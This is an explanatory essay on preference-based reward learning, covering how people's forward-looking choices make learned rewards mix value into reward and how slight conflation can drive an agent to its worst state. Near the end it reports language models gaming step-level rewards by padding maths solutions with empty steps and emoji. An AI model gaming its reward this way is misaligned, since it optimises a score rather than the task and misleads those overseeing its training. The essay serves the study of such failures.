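3. If the person picks a clip with probability $p$ and the learner predicts $z$, the average loss is $-[\,p\ln z + (1-p)\ln(1-z)\,]$. Its slope in $z$ is $(z-p)/(z(1-z))$, which is zero only at $z = p$. So the learner does best on any one pair by predicting exactly how often she picks each clip.
4. Setting $\hat r = V$ makes the prediction exact for every pair at once. No reward function can have a lower loss, and any other that does equally well must also be exact for every pair.
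5. The logistic function never gives the same probability for two different inputs. An exact prediction therefore means that $\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1') = V(s_1) - V(s_1')$.
6. Adding up these differences along a chain of compared states gives the same equation for any two states. So $\hat r(s) = V(s) + k$, with the same constant $k$ everywhere.

The old corridor, with the street at its east end, shows this with numbers. A person who wants to get out quickly compares the two possible steps from each room (values in brackets):

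| Both clips start in | Better clip ends in | Worse clip ends in | Difference in value | She picks the better clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | room 2 (−2) | room 1, at the wall (−3) | 1 | 73% |
| Room 2 | room 3 (−1) | room 1 (−3) | 2 | 88% |
| Room 3 | street (0) | room 2 (−2) | 2 | 88% |

If the fitted reward of the street is set to 0, the choices from room 3 put room 2 at −2, the choices from room 1 then put room 1 at −3, and the choices from room 2 put room 3 at −1. The true reward is −1 in every room. The person prefers room 3 to room 1 only because it is nearer the street, but the fitted rewards imply that she likes room 3 for its own sake.

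The proof counts the reward of the last state, $\hat r(s_1)$, in the learner's score, although the general formula for partial return stops one state earlier, at $s_{T-1}$. Read literally, that formula would give both one-step clips the same score, $\hat r(s_0)$, so the learner would predict even odds every time and learn nothing. Marklund and colleagues avoid this by renumbering the states for single steps so that the sum includes both states. The theorem depends on this choice, which is reasonable because the last state is on the screen.

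A learner can also get a similar result without counting the last state. The reward function in Christiano and colleagues scores an observation and an action, so it can include the person's expectations in the action's reward. When each action has only one possible outcome, a person who chooses by bootstrapped return scores a single step as $r(s_0,a_0) + V(s_1)$, which is the action's value up to a constant. A learner that fits $\hat r(s_0,a_0)$ to such choices will treat that sum as immediate reward.

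The proof holds for any function $V$, even if the person's expectations are wrong. If she mistakenly thinks that a state leads somewhere good, the state still gets a high reward.

Knox and colleagues point out that segments are also a single step long in the best-known uses of reward learning, which fine-tune large language models. A person typically compares two answers to the same prompt, much as the person in the theorem compares two steps from the same state. If she picks an answer because of what she expects to come of it, the learner credits the answer itself. The theorem carries over only in part when people never compare answers to different prompts. No chain of comparisons then links answers across prompts, so the choices determine the fitted rewards only within each prompt.

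### Longer clips

Marklund and colleagues say that with longer segments, the learner recovers a blend of reward and value rather than the exact value function. They don't prove this, but the reason isn't hard to see. A person who chooses by bootstrapped return counts a state's reward if the state comes in the middle of a segment, and its value if it comes last. The learner has to use the same number for the state in both places.

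In a made-up example, a person compares pairs of two-step clips. States X and N both have a reward of 0, so the learner should find no difference in reward between them. But X is a good stepping stone, with a value of 2, while N has a value of 0. When two clips differ only in whether the middle state is X or N, the person is indifferent and picks X half the time. When they differ only in whether the final state is X or N, she picks X 88 per cent of the time. The learner's best single estimate of the reward difference is the one that matches her average rate. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, she picks X 69 per cent of the time overall, and the learner rates X 0.80 above N. If only one pair in ten differs in the final state, she picks X 54 per cent of the time, and the estimated difference falls to 0.15.

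So longer clips can reduce the share of value in the mixture, at least when states seldom come last, but they don't remove it. Unlike with single steps, the size of the error also depends on which pairs people see.

Marklund and Van Roy show that this dependence can even reverse the order of two actions. From the same state a person can take action A, with a reward of 0, or action B, with a reward of 0.5. Either action may lead to a good state with a value of 1 or a bad state with a value of −1. Their pair consists of a clip in which A leads to the good state and one in which B leads to the bad state. A scores $0 + 1 = 1$ and B scores $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so the person usually picks A. A learner that assumes partial return ignores where the clips end and concludes that A itself is more rewarding. The table adds the other possible pairs:

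| A leads to | B leads to | Score of A's clip | Score of B's clip | She picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good state | bad state | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| bad state | good state | −1 | 1.5 | 8% |
| good state | good state | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| bad state | bad state | −1 | −0.5 | 38% |

If people see only pairs with different endings, the learner gets the order wrong when A has the good ending in more than about 57 per cent of them. With an even split it gets the order right, but rates B only 0.21 higher than A instead of 0.5. More data won't help, because Marklund and Van Roy already assume that people see every pair infinitely often, with some pairs coming up more often than others. They add that if the end values are large enough, a suitable mix of pairs can make the learner rank the actions in any order, even when the person's expectations are correct.

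This can matter even if nobody chooses the pairs maliciously, because the clips come from the agent's own behaviour. If the agent has so far tended to take A in promising situations and B in hopeless ones, A will look better than it is.

### Do people choose this way?

This explanation assumes that people consider what would happen after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy cite results by Christiano and colleagues in which the learned reward functions reflected future rewards. These results fit the theory, but they are indirect evidence because they concern what the learner produced rather than how people made their choices.

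Knox and colleagues tested people's choices directly. They had a rival to partial return in mind, based on regret. Where each action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment is

$$\mathrm{regret}(h) = V_*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T)\Big)$$

A segment's regret measures how far it falls short of the best the agent could have done from the same start. A segment of optimal actions has a regret of 0. The person picks $h$ over $h'$ with probability $\sigma(\mathrm{regret}(h') - \mathrm{regret}(h))$, so she is more likely to pick the segment with less regret.

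The part in brackets is the bootstrapped return, calculated with the optimal value function. Regret also takes into account the value of the starting state. In the old corridor, a step east from room 1 and a step west from room 3 both give a reward of −1 and end in room 2, so their bootstrapped returns are equal, at −3. But the step east was the best available, so its regret is 0, while the step west has a regret of 2. A person who chooses by bootstrapped return is indifferent between them. Someone who chooses by regret picks the step east 88 per cent of the time, because she is judging how well the agent acted as well as where it ended up.

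The two models also differ when outcomes are uncertain. If an agent buys a lottery ticket and wins, the bootstrapped return is high. Knox and colleagues define regret in such cases as minus the sum of the advantages of the actions taken, so buying the ticket still counts as a mistake. They suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how researchers train them and word the question. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, whereas Marklund and Van Roy let $V$ be whatever the person expects.

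Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, with instructions that gave rewards and penalties as sums of money. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either one ended the trip. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small bonuses for coins and small penalties for roadblocks. The researchers therefore knew what the participants were supposed to want and could calculate the partial return and regret of any clip.

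Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Knox and colleagues dropped 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

People did look ahead. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The regret model also predicted their choices better than partial return did. On choices not used to fit the models, its average loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The gaps are small, since partial return gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 54 per cent and regret gave them roughly 56 per cent. The comparison was hard by design, because the researchers picked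 many pairs on which the two models disagreed.

In an appendix they fitted a more flexible model, which gives separate weights to the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. Partial return, bootstrapped return and regret are all special cases of it:

| Model | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
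| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

The participants gave the value of the last state almost as much weight as the rewards they had seen, which is evidence against partial return. The weight they gave the value of the first state was about halfway between its weights under bootstrapped return and regret. The flexible model had a loss of 0.55, lower than that of either partial return or regret, so neither describes people exactly.

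For the theorem about single steps, it hardly matters whether bootstrapped return or regret better describes how people choose. Both clips start in the same state, so that state's value cancels, whatever weight people give it. If each action has only one possible outcome, a learner that scores states will still learn the value function from people who choose by regret. A learner that can score actions will instead learn the advantage from them. Mistaking the advantage for reward is much safer than mistaking value for reward, and the later paper by Knox and colleagues covers this case.

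One result of the van experiment favours the standard method. When Knox and colleagues used all 1,812 preferences, a learner that assumed partial return found a nearly optimal way to drive, even though the people who taught it had looked ahead. With only the first 1,437 preferences, it had done far worse than a van that moved at random, but for a different reason. In each of those pairs, both clips had the same number of moves before the trip ended, so adding a constant to every reward left the predictions unchanged, and the preferences couldn't establish whether an extra move was good or bad. Adding clips that ended early fixed this. The learner also had to build its reward from only six features of the task, which probably left it little room to reward a square for being near the destination, a limit that a neural network that sees the whole map doesn't have.

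People seem to look ahead when they give praise and blame as well. Marklund and colleagues report that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with rewards and punishments*, found that people's feedback often reflects how good an action is compared with the best one available. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) state their conclusion in their title, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. A teacher who says "good" when a pupil turns towards the door means that the turn was the right move, not that the pupil should keep turning. The 2015 paper also showed that an agent that takes such feedback as immediate reward may learn to stay in states that have no reward.

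## Why can a slight mixture of means and ends produce the worst outcome?

In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, a slightly wrong reward function makes an agent settle permanently in the worst state, which has no reward. The example is small enough to check by hand.

### Three states

The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, which has a reward of 0. It can stay there or try to leave, and each attempt succeeds with probability $\epsilon$. Leaving takes it to the means, which has a reward of −1. From the means it can move to the end, or it can stay and receive another −1 for every further step. The end has a large reward, $M$, and after one step there the agent returns to the common state whatever it does.

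A fishing robot would be in much the same position. For most of the day it waits for a bite. Once a fish is on the hook, the robot has to tire it out, which drains the battery and does nobody any good in itself. The robot can then land the fish, which is what its owner wants, and cast again, or it can keep the fish on the line.

Suppose $M$ is 1,000 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. Three policies are worth comparing, since an agent that chooses at random between staying and moving can't beat the best of them or do worse than the worst:

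- The agent never leaves the common state. Its average reward is 0.
- The agent always moves. It waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step at the means and one at the end. A round of 102 steps earns 999, or 9.794 per step, which is the best average any policy can reach.
- The agent goes to the means and stays there. Its average is −1, because the wait beforehand doesn't count in the long run. No state has a lower reward, so no policy can do worse.

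For any $M$ above 1, the best average is

$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

Only differences between values matter here, so the common state can have a value of 0. The means then has a value of 979.4 despite its penalty, because an agent already there has skipped the wait of 100 steps, and an average step is worth 9.794 under the best policy. The end has a value of 990.2, because it gives 1,000 at once, less the 9.8 that an average step would have earned.

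### Mixing value into reward

In the exact definition that Marklund and colleagues give, a proxy reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if there are numbers $c > 0$, $k$ and $\beta$ such that, for every state $s$,

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

When the degree of conflation, $\beta$, is just above 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and when $\beta$ is 1, the proxy is the value function. The numbers $c$ and $k$ are there because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which policies are best.

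The definition assumes that value isn't just a rescaled version of reward. If it were, mixing the two would change nothing. Under this assumption, Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy has at most one degree of conflation.

With $\beta = 0.05$, $c = 1$ and $k = 0$, the means gets a proxy reward of $0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 979.4 = 48.0$. The end gets $0.95 \times 1000 + 0.05 \times 990.2 = 999.5$.

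| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 979.4 | 48.0 |
| End | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.5 |

This proxy looks quite good. It ranks the end far above the means, and its only sizeable error is 49 points at the means, on a scale that runs to 1,000. But an agent that optimises it does the worst thing possible:

| Policy | True average | Proxy average |
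|---|---|---|
| Never leave the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Go to the means and stay | −1 | 48.0 |

The agent can collect 48 points at every step if it stays at the means, but it can collect the 999.5 points at the end only once in 102 steps. So it stays at the means, where its true reward is −1 per step, just as the fishing robot keeps its fish on the line until the battery runs out.

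The error only has to exceed the best average reward of 9.8, not the end's 1,000 points. The means is worth $r_*/\epsilon$, or 100 times the best average, because it saves an average wait of 100 steps. Five per cent of that is five times the best average. The rarer the end, the larger this multiple, and the smaller the share of the means' value needed to make staying at the means attractive.

In this case the switch comes at a $\beta$ of about 1.1 per cent. Below it, an agent that optimises the proxy behaves perfectly, and above it the agent behaves as badly as possible. For other values of $M$ and $\epsilon$, staying wins when

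$$\beta > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon M}{(1+\epsilon)M-(2+\epsilon)\,r_*}$$

which is close to $\epsilon + 1/M$ when the end is rare and its reward large.

| $\epsilon$ | $M$ | Best true average | Degree of conflation at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 249.8 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 83.3 | 10.9% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 9.8 | 1.1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.09 | 11.2% |

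This can happen even if the proxy isn't an exact mixture. Marklund and colleagues also consider a proxy that is right everywhere except at the means, where it gives $M/20$, or 50 points here. The agent stays at the means with this proxy too, and would do so for anything above 9.9 points, less than a hundredth of what the end gives. This matters because Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

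### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues generalises this within the three-state example. Suppose a proxy conflates reward and value to at least a fixed degree $\beta_* > 0$ that doesn't depend on $M$ or $\epsilon$. Then, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average reward of −1.

To prove it, number the common state, the means and the end 1, 2 and 3. An agent that stays at the means earns $\hat r(2)$ per step under the proxy. One that always moves earns $\big(\hat r(1)+\epsilon\,\hat r(2)+\epsilon\,\hat r(3)\big)/(1+2\epsilon)$. A little rearranging shows that staying is better than always moving when

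$$(1+\epsilon)\,\hat r(2) > \hat r(1)+\epsilon\,\hat r(3)$$

The proxy rewards depend on the differences in value, which are $V_*(3)-V_*(1) = M-r_*$ and $V_*(2)-V_*(3) = -1-r_*$. Mixing them with the differences in true reward gives

$$c\big[\hat r(3)-\hat r(1)\big] = M-\beta r_*$$
$$c\big[\hat r(2)-\hat r(3)\big] = -(M+1)+\beta(M-r_*)$$

Multiply the lower equation by $1+\epsilon$ and add the upper one. The left side becomes $c\big[(1+\epsilon)\hat r(2)-\hat r(1)-\epsilon\,\hat r(3)\big]$, so staying beats moving whenever the right side is positive. Marklund and colleagues show that if $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$, the right side is greater than

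$$\frac{2\beta_*^2}{9}\,M - 2 > 0$$

We still have to show that staying at the means beats never leaving the common state. Reward and value are both higher at the end than at the common state, so any mixture of them is too, and $\hat r(3) > \hat r(1)$. By the inequality for staying, $\hat r(2)$ is greater than a weighted average of $\hat r(1)$ and $\hat r(3)$, which is itself greater than $\hat r(1)$. Therefore $\hat r(2) > \hat r(1)$, which completes the proof.

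The worked case meets only one of the proof's two conditions. With a $\beta_*$ of 0.05, the proof requires $\epsilon$ to be below 0.0167 and $M$ to be above 3,600. In the worked case, $\epsilon$ is 0.01, but $M$ is only 1,000. The agent can still stay, and does, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They are also much stricter than they need to be, since for an $M$ of 1,000 they guarantee the bad outcome only when the degree of conflation is above 9.5 per cent, more than eight times the real switching point.

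The theorem shows that any degree of conflation, however slight, is disastrous for some values of $M$ and $\epsilon$. But a slight conflation need not be disastrous in a given environment. In the worked case, a $\beta$ of 1 per cent does no harm.

### When the agent learns from choices

Standard reward learning can produce much more than a slight mixture. When people compare single steps and look ahead as they choose, the learned reward can equal the value function up to a constant, which is a $\beta$ of 1. Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues applies this to the three-state example. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, an agent that optimises the learned reward goes to the means and stays there if

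$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

An environment can easily meet this condition. $M$ needs to be only just over 1.01 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and above 2.33 when $\epsilon$ is 0.5, so the end no longer has to be rare or especially rewarding.

With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $M = 3$, the agent now waits two steps on average, so a round takes four steps and earns $3 - 1 = 2$, or 0.5 per step. The common state has a value of 0, the means 1 and the end 2.5.

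A person first compares a step from the common state to the means with one that stays in the common state. The values differ by 1, so she picks the means 73 per cent of the time. She then compares a step from the means to the end with one that stays at the means. The values differ by 1.5, so she picks the end 82 per cent of the time. With enough such choices, the learner settles on rewards of 0 for the common state, 1 for the means and 2.5 for the end. Under these rewards, a full round earns 3.5 in four steps, or 0.875 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step, so the agent stays at the means.

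Her usual choices were both sensible, and the learned rewards put the three states in the right order. When asked directly, she said four times out of five that the agent should move on from the means, yet the agent trained on her answers never does. Her comparisons covered only one step at a time, so they didn't show that moving to the end restarts the wait.

Marklund and colleagues add that longer clips also lead to severe misalignment, but Theorem 3 doesn't cover that case. With longer clips, the blend the learner recovers needn't be an exact mixture of the kind in Theorem 1.

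### Why a small tilt changes the winner

Geometry also helps explain why the agent's behaviour changes so abruptly. A policy's average reward depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state. The three shares add up to 1, so each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners represent spending all the time in the common state, at the means, or at the end.

Policies can't reach most of this triangle, because in the worked case none can spend more than 1/102 of its time at the end. The points they can reach form a much flatter triangle inside it. The long base of this flatter triangle runs from the common-state corner to the means corner. Its third corner, the policy of always moving, lies just above the base, near the common-state corner.

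A reward function is a direction in this picture. The average reward is the sum of each state's reward times the share of time spent there, so it rises steadily in one direction. The best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. The true reward points almost straight up, towards the end, so the best policy is the raised corner.

But the edge from that corner down to the means is very long and almost level, like a shelf that is slightly higher at one end. A small tilt makes the other end higher.

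If the large triangle is equilateral with the end at the top, the true reward points 0.05 degrees to the left of vertical. The winner changes once the reward points more than 0.49 degrees to the right, the angle at which it is perpendicular to the long edge. The value function points 59 degrees to the right, so mixing in a little of it turns the reward that way. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the proxy points 2.4 degrees to the right, well past the threshold. Making the end rarer flattens the triangle and brings the threshold closer to vertical.

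*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same geometry for any environment with finitely many states and actions. The policies form a many-sided solid whose corners are policies that never act at random, and every reward function is a direction. In an example with two states and two actions, the best policy for the proxy jumps to another corner when the angle between the true and proxy rewards passes a critical value.

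They also tested how often optimising a wrong reward backfires, using grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They mixed a random true reward with another random reward and optimised the mixture. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, stronger optimisation first increased the true reward and then reduced it. The errors were random and didn't favour means, and the true reward can fall from its peak without getting close to the worst possible outcome. Still, the result suggests that a jump to a worse corner isn't limited to the three-state example.

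How far the mixture seems to depart from the true reward depends on how one measures the angle between them. Karwowski and colleagues count how often the agent takes each action in each state, and they ignore any part of a reward that no policy can affect. By that measure, with almost no discounting of later steps, the true reward and the 5 per cent mixture are about 113 degrees apart. The two reward functions give similar scores to two of the three states, but they give very different values to the changes an agent can actually make. The agent can raise its time at the means from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, but it can never spend more than 1 per cent of its time at the end itself.

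### What the environment has to be like

Marklund and colleagues hold two properties of the environment responsible:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Some states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

Changing the example shows what each property contributes. If the end is easy to get back to, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.5, while $M$ is still 1,000 and $\beta$ is still 0.05, the means has a proxy reward of 24.0. But always moving gives the agent 252.9 per step under the proxy, so the agent keeps moving.

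We now return $\epsilon$ to 0.01 and assume the agent can't stay at the means, because every hooked fish comes in at once. The proxy still overrates the means, but the agent can collect that extra reward only once a round, on its way to the end, so it behaves perfectly.

The outcome is so bad because the reward at the means is low. If the means had a true reward of 9 instead of −1, an agent that optimised the 5 per cent mixture would still stay there, but it would earn 9 per step, compared with 9.9 for the best policy. Its owner might hardly notice the difference.

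As of March 2026, when the conference version came out, no general theorem covered environments where means are easy to return to and true reward is sparse. Slides for a 2025 talk on the work by Marklund and colleagues state the idea informally for such environments, but the formal theorem that follows covers only the three states.

Part of the argument does carry over easily. Take any environment in which the agent can stay in some state $x$ forever, and shift the values so that they average 0 over the time the optimal policy spends in each state. Under a mixture of degree $\beta$, the optimal policy then earns $(1-\beta)\,r_*$ per step, and staying at $x$ earns $(1-\beta)\,r(x)+\beta V_*(x)$. So staying beats the optimal policy when

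$$\beta\,V_*(x) > (1-\beta)\,\big(r_* - r(x)\big)$$

This gives the same switching point of 1.1 per cent for the means in the worked case. But in a larger environment, it shows only that the agent will abandon the optimal policy, not what it will do instead. The three-state example has only two other corners the agent can jump to, while a realistic environment has a vast number, and the one that scores highest under the proxy might be nearly as good as the best policy or nearly as bad as the worst.

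## When does a slight mixture do little harm?

In the three-state example, a proxy with a 5 per cent share of value made the agent settle in the worst state. The same proxy does no harm if the agent is less patient, and a 5 per cent share can't do much harm in a world where the agent can get quickly from any state to any other. The harm also depends on whether the agent can collect the extra reward repeatedly. For a long time, developers trained chatbots on one answer at a time, so the chatbots couldn't do this.

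### How large is a slight error?

The degree of conflation is a weight, and a small weight on a large value can make a large error. The size of the error is a better guide to the harm. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ by at most $\delta$ in every state. A policy's average reward is a weighted average of the rewards in the states it visits, so its true and proxy averages also differ by at most $\delta$. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the proxy and $\pi_*$ is the best under the true reward, then

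$$r_{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; \hat r_{\hat\pi} - \delta \;\ge\; \hat r_{\pi_*} - \delta \;\ge\; r_{\pi_*} - 2\delta$$

The first and last steps of the argument each add an error of at most $\delta$, and the middle step holds because no policy scores higher than $\hat\pi$ under the proxy. The agent therefore loses at most $2\delta$ per time step in any environment, whatever caused the error.

The agent can lose that much. Suppose it has to choose between two states where it can stay forever, with true rewards of $2\delta$ and 0. If the proxy reward is $\delta$ too low for the better state and $\delta$ too high for the worse one, both states get a proxy reward of $\delta$, and the agent may pick the worse one.

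In the worked case, the end is worth 1,000 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds once in 100 times. Although the mixture is only 5 per cent, it produces a large error, giving the means a reward of 48 instead of −1. So $\delta$ is 49, and the bound allows a loss of 98 per step. The bound therefore rules out no policy, because even the worst loses only 10.8.

The bound guarantees good behaviour here only if $\delta$ is below 4.9, since both alternatives to always moving lose at least 9.8. A weight of just under 0.5 per cent is small enough. Adding a constant to every proxy reward changes no decisions but can centre the errors on zero. The loss is then at most the gap between the highest and lowest error, which extends the guarantee to a weight of almost 1 per cent. The agent actually switches at 1.1 per cent, so this tighter bound is nearly exact here.

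In the main theorem of Marklund and colleagues, the weight stays above a fixed minimum $\beta_*$ while the end becomes more rewarding and harder to reach. The error at the means is then at least about $\beta_* M$, while the best average reward per step is about $\epsilon M$. So even a slight weight produces an error that becomes very large compared with that average. The theorem is still worrying for someone who designs reward learning, because better methods may reduce the weight of value in the proxy but can't make the values themselves smaller.

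Values differ greatly only when some states are hard to reach. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average. From a poor state, it can travel to a good one and carry on from there. Each step of the journey earns at least the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, so it costs the agent at most $r_* - r_{\min}$ compared with the best average. No two values can therefore differ by more than $D\,(r_* - r_{\min})$. Dividing the mixture by $1-\beta$, which changes no decisions, turns it into the true reward plus $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the value. This gives

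$$\text{loss per step} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D\,(r_* - r_{\min})$$

No policy can lose more than $r_* - r_{\min}$ per step, so the mixture does at most $\beta D/(1-\beta)$ of the worst possible harm. If attempts to leave the common state succeed half the time, $D$ is 3, and a 5 per cent mixture can do at most 16 per cent of the worst harm, though it actually does none. In the worked case $D$ is 101, and the formula gives more than 500 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

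As a rule of thumb, a weight of $\beta$ is safe if the agent can get from any state to any other in far fewer than $1/\beta$ steps. For a weight of 5 per cent, that means far fewer than 20 steps. Many real tasks take longer, and some include irreversible steps, which make $D$ infinite. This argument doesn't rule out harm in such tasks, though a slight mixture may still be harmless in them.

A large $\delta$ needn't mean harm either, because reward shaping can change rewards by thousands of points without changing which policies are best. *STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances between reward functions that avoid this problem. Two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Each distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so it is small exactly when the possible loss is small. Any other distance that gives both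 bounds must agree with these up to constant factors. Karwowski and colleagues' angle between reward functions has a similar advantage, and by that measure the 5 per cent mixture isn't slight.

### How patient is the agent?

So far the agent has cared as much about the distant future as about the next step. Many reinforcement learning agents instead use a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Roughly, an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ cares about the next 20 steps, and one with $\gamma = 0.99$ cares about the next 100.

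Take an agent at the means that optimises the 5 per cent mixture. Staying there forever is worth $\hat r(2)/(1-\gamma)$. If it always moves instead, its total is

$$\frac{\hat r(2) + \gamma\,\hat r(3)}{1-\gamma^2\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\epsilon\gamma}{1-(1-\epsilon)\gamma}$$

where $\hat r(2) = 48.0$ and $\hat r(3) = 999.5$ are the proxy rewards of the means and the end, and $\kappa$ is the average discount from the wait in the common state.

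| Discount factor | Worth of staying at the means | Worth of always moving | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 960 | 1,166 | moves on |
| 0.96 | 1,201 | 1,226 | moves on |
| 0.97 | 1,601 | 1,321 | stays |
| 0.99 | 4,802 | 2,025 | stays |

The switch comes at about 0.961. An agent that cares about 20 steps can expect about 960 points from staying and 1,000 from moving on, so it moves on. An agent that cares about 100 steps can expect 4,800 from staying, so it stays. The less patient agent does exactly what the person wants, even though it doesn't share her concern for the long run.

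The discounting that provides this protection can also stop an agent from starting worthwhile long tasks. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step for 100 steps and then earns 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.95, the 1,000 points are worth only 5.9 at the start and the losses add up to 19.9, so the agent never begins. With a factor of 0.99, the 1,000 points are worth 366 against losses of 63, so it does the task. People who want AI systems to carry out long projects will therefore want systems that discount the future less.

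A fairly short horizon can also help when data is scarce. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a system with only a few expert demonstrations may do better to use a smaller discount factor than the true one, both to learn the reward and to plan with it. A shorter horizon limits the damage from a badly estimated reward but makes the plans themselves worse, so an intermediate horizon works best. The paper analyzes errors from scarce data, not from conflating ends with means, but the trade-off is much the same.

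Impatience helps little when value makes up much of the proxy. If the proxy is the value function itself, the means earns 979 per step and the end earns 990. The agent then moves on to the end only if its discount factor is below about 0.011, which in practice means picking the best next state and ignoring everything after it.

### Paying for position or for progress

A designer can reward the agent for getting closer to an end based on its position or its latest progress. In the worked case, a position bonus adds 5 per cent of a state's value on every step the agent spends there, while a progress bonus adds 5 per cent of the change in value.

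| Step | Bonus for position | Bonus for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Common state to means | 0 | 49.0 |
| Stay at the means | 49.0 | 0 |
| Means to end | 49.0 | 0.5 |
| End to common state | 49.5 | −49.5 |

Over a full round, the bonuses for progress add up to zero, as the shaping theorem requires. Conflating means with ends adds a bonus for position instead, so an agent that stays at the means for 100 steps collects 4,897 points for its position and none for progress.

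Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran into this problem when training language models to solve maths problems. They used a second model to rate each step of a solution. To train it, they had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. The ratings were therefore largely judgements about position, that is, whether a solution could still succeed from that point.

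They then trained a small language model using these ratings as rewards, along with a reward for correct answers. It learned to pad its solutions with empty steps, and later with single words and emoji. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 each, and collected 146 points in total.

The problem was partly that the rating model didn't detect nonsense. But a better model might not have helped much. Adding an empty step to a promising solution doesn't change its chance of success, so even a perfect estimate of that chance would have stayed high.

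Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each rating and sets any positive result to zero, so steps rated above the threshold earn nothing and steps rated below it lose points. *Delta* gives each step its own rating minus the next step's. When these differences are added up from any step onwards, the later ratings cancel and leave just that step's own rating, however many steps follow. The ratings in a bonus for progress cancel in a similar way, but that bonus would be positive when the ratings rise.

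| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and step ratings | 11.2% |
| The same with Clip | 30.3% |
| The same with Delta | 30.7% |
| The same with both | 31.4% |

The figure of 11.2 per cent comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy got worse after that. Both repairs prevented the collapse, but even together they beat the reward for correct answers alone by less than one percentage point. Simpler remedies were less reliable. In tests on artificial solutions, applying a fixed penalty per step or adjusting the reward for length could still give repetition a higher reward than a correct solution.

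*Stop Summation* (2025) attributes the problem to adding up the ratings. A model trained on their sum came to favour "thinking" steps, which scored well, over attempts at a solution. The paper proposes scoring a solution by its worst step, so that adding good steps doesn't raise the score.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

A learner that mistakes judgements of regret for judgements of reward can end up learning the advantage function instead of the reward. Knox and colleagues proved in their later paper that an exact advantage function is a safe reward as long as the world stays the same. No advantage is above 0, so no policy can collect more than 0, and a policy collects exactly 0 only if it always takes a best action. In the worked case, staying at the means has an advantage of −10.8, so the agent loses 10.8 on every step it stays, however patient it is.

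A real learner has only an estimate of the advantage, and, as in the van experiment, it can't learn where zero should be from comparisons of equally long clips. This matters if the agent can go round in a *loop*, behaviour that starts and ends in the same state. If any loop has a positive total, an agent that adds up its rewards will go round forever. If every loop has a negative total, it will look for a way to finish, even when the person wants it to continue. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated advantage avoids this problem, because adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change which action is highest.

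Knox and colleagues compared these two kinds of agent in 90 small grid worlds. They learned the advantages from 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated comparisons, using clips one or two moves long, with and without random mistakes. The two agents performed differently in 75 of the 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

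These results are reassuring about the mechanism, but the 7 per cent rate may not carry over to real tasks. The grids had at most ten squares, and the simulated people chose exactly as the regret model predicts. In a third of the worlds, the researchers had arranged the rewards so that it was best never to finish. Also, 75 is the number of runs in which the two agents differed, not the number in which an agent behaved badly.

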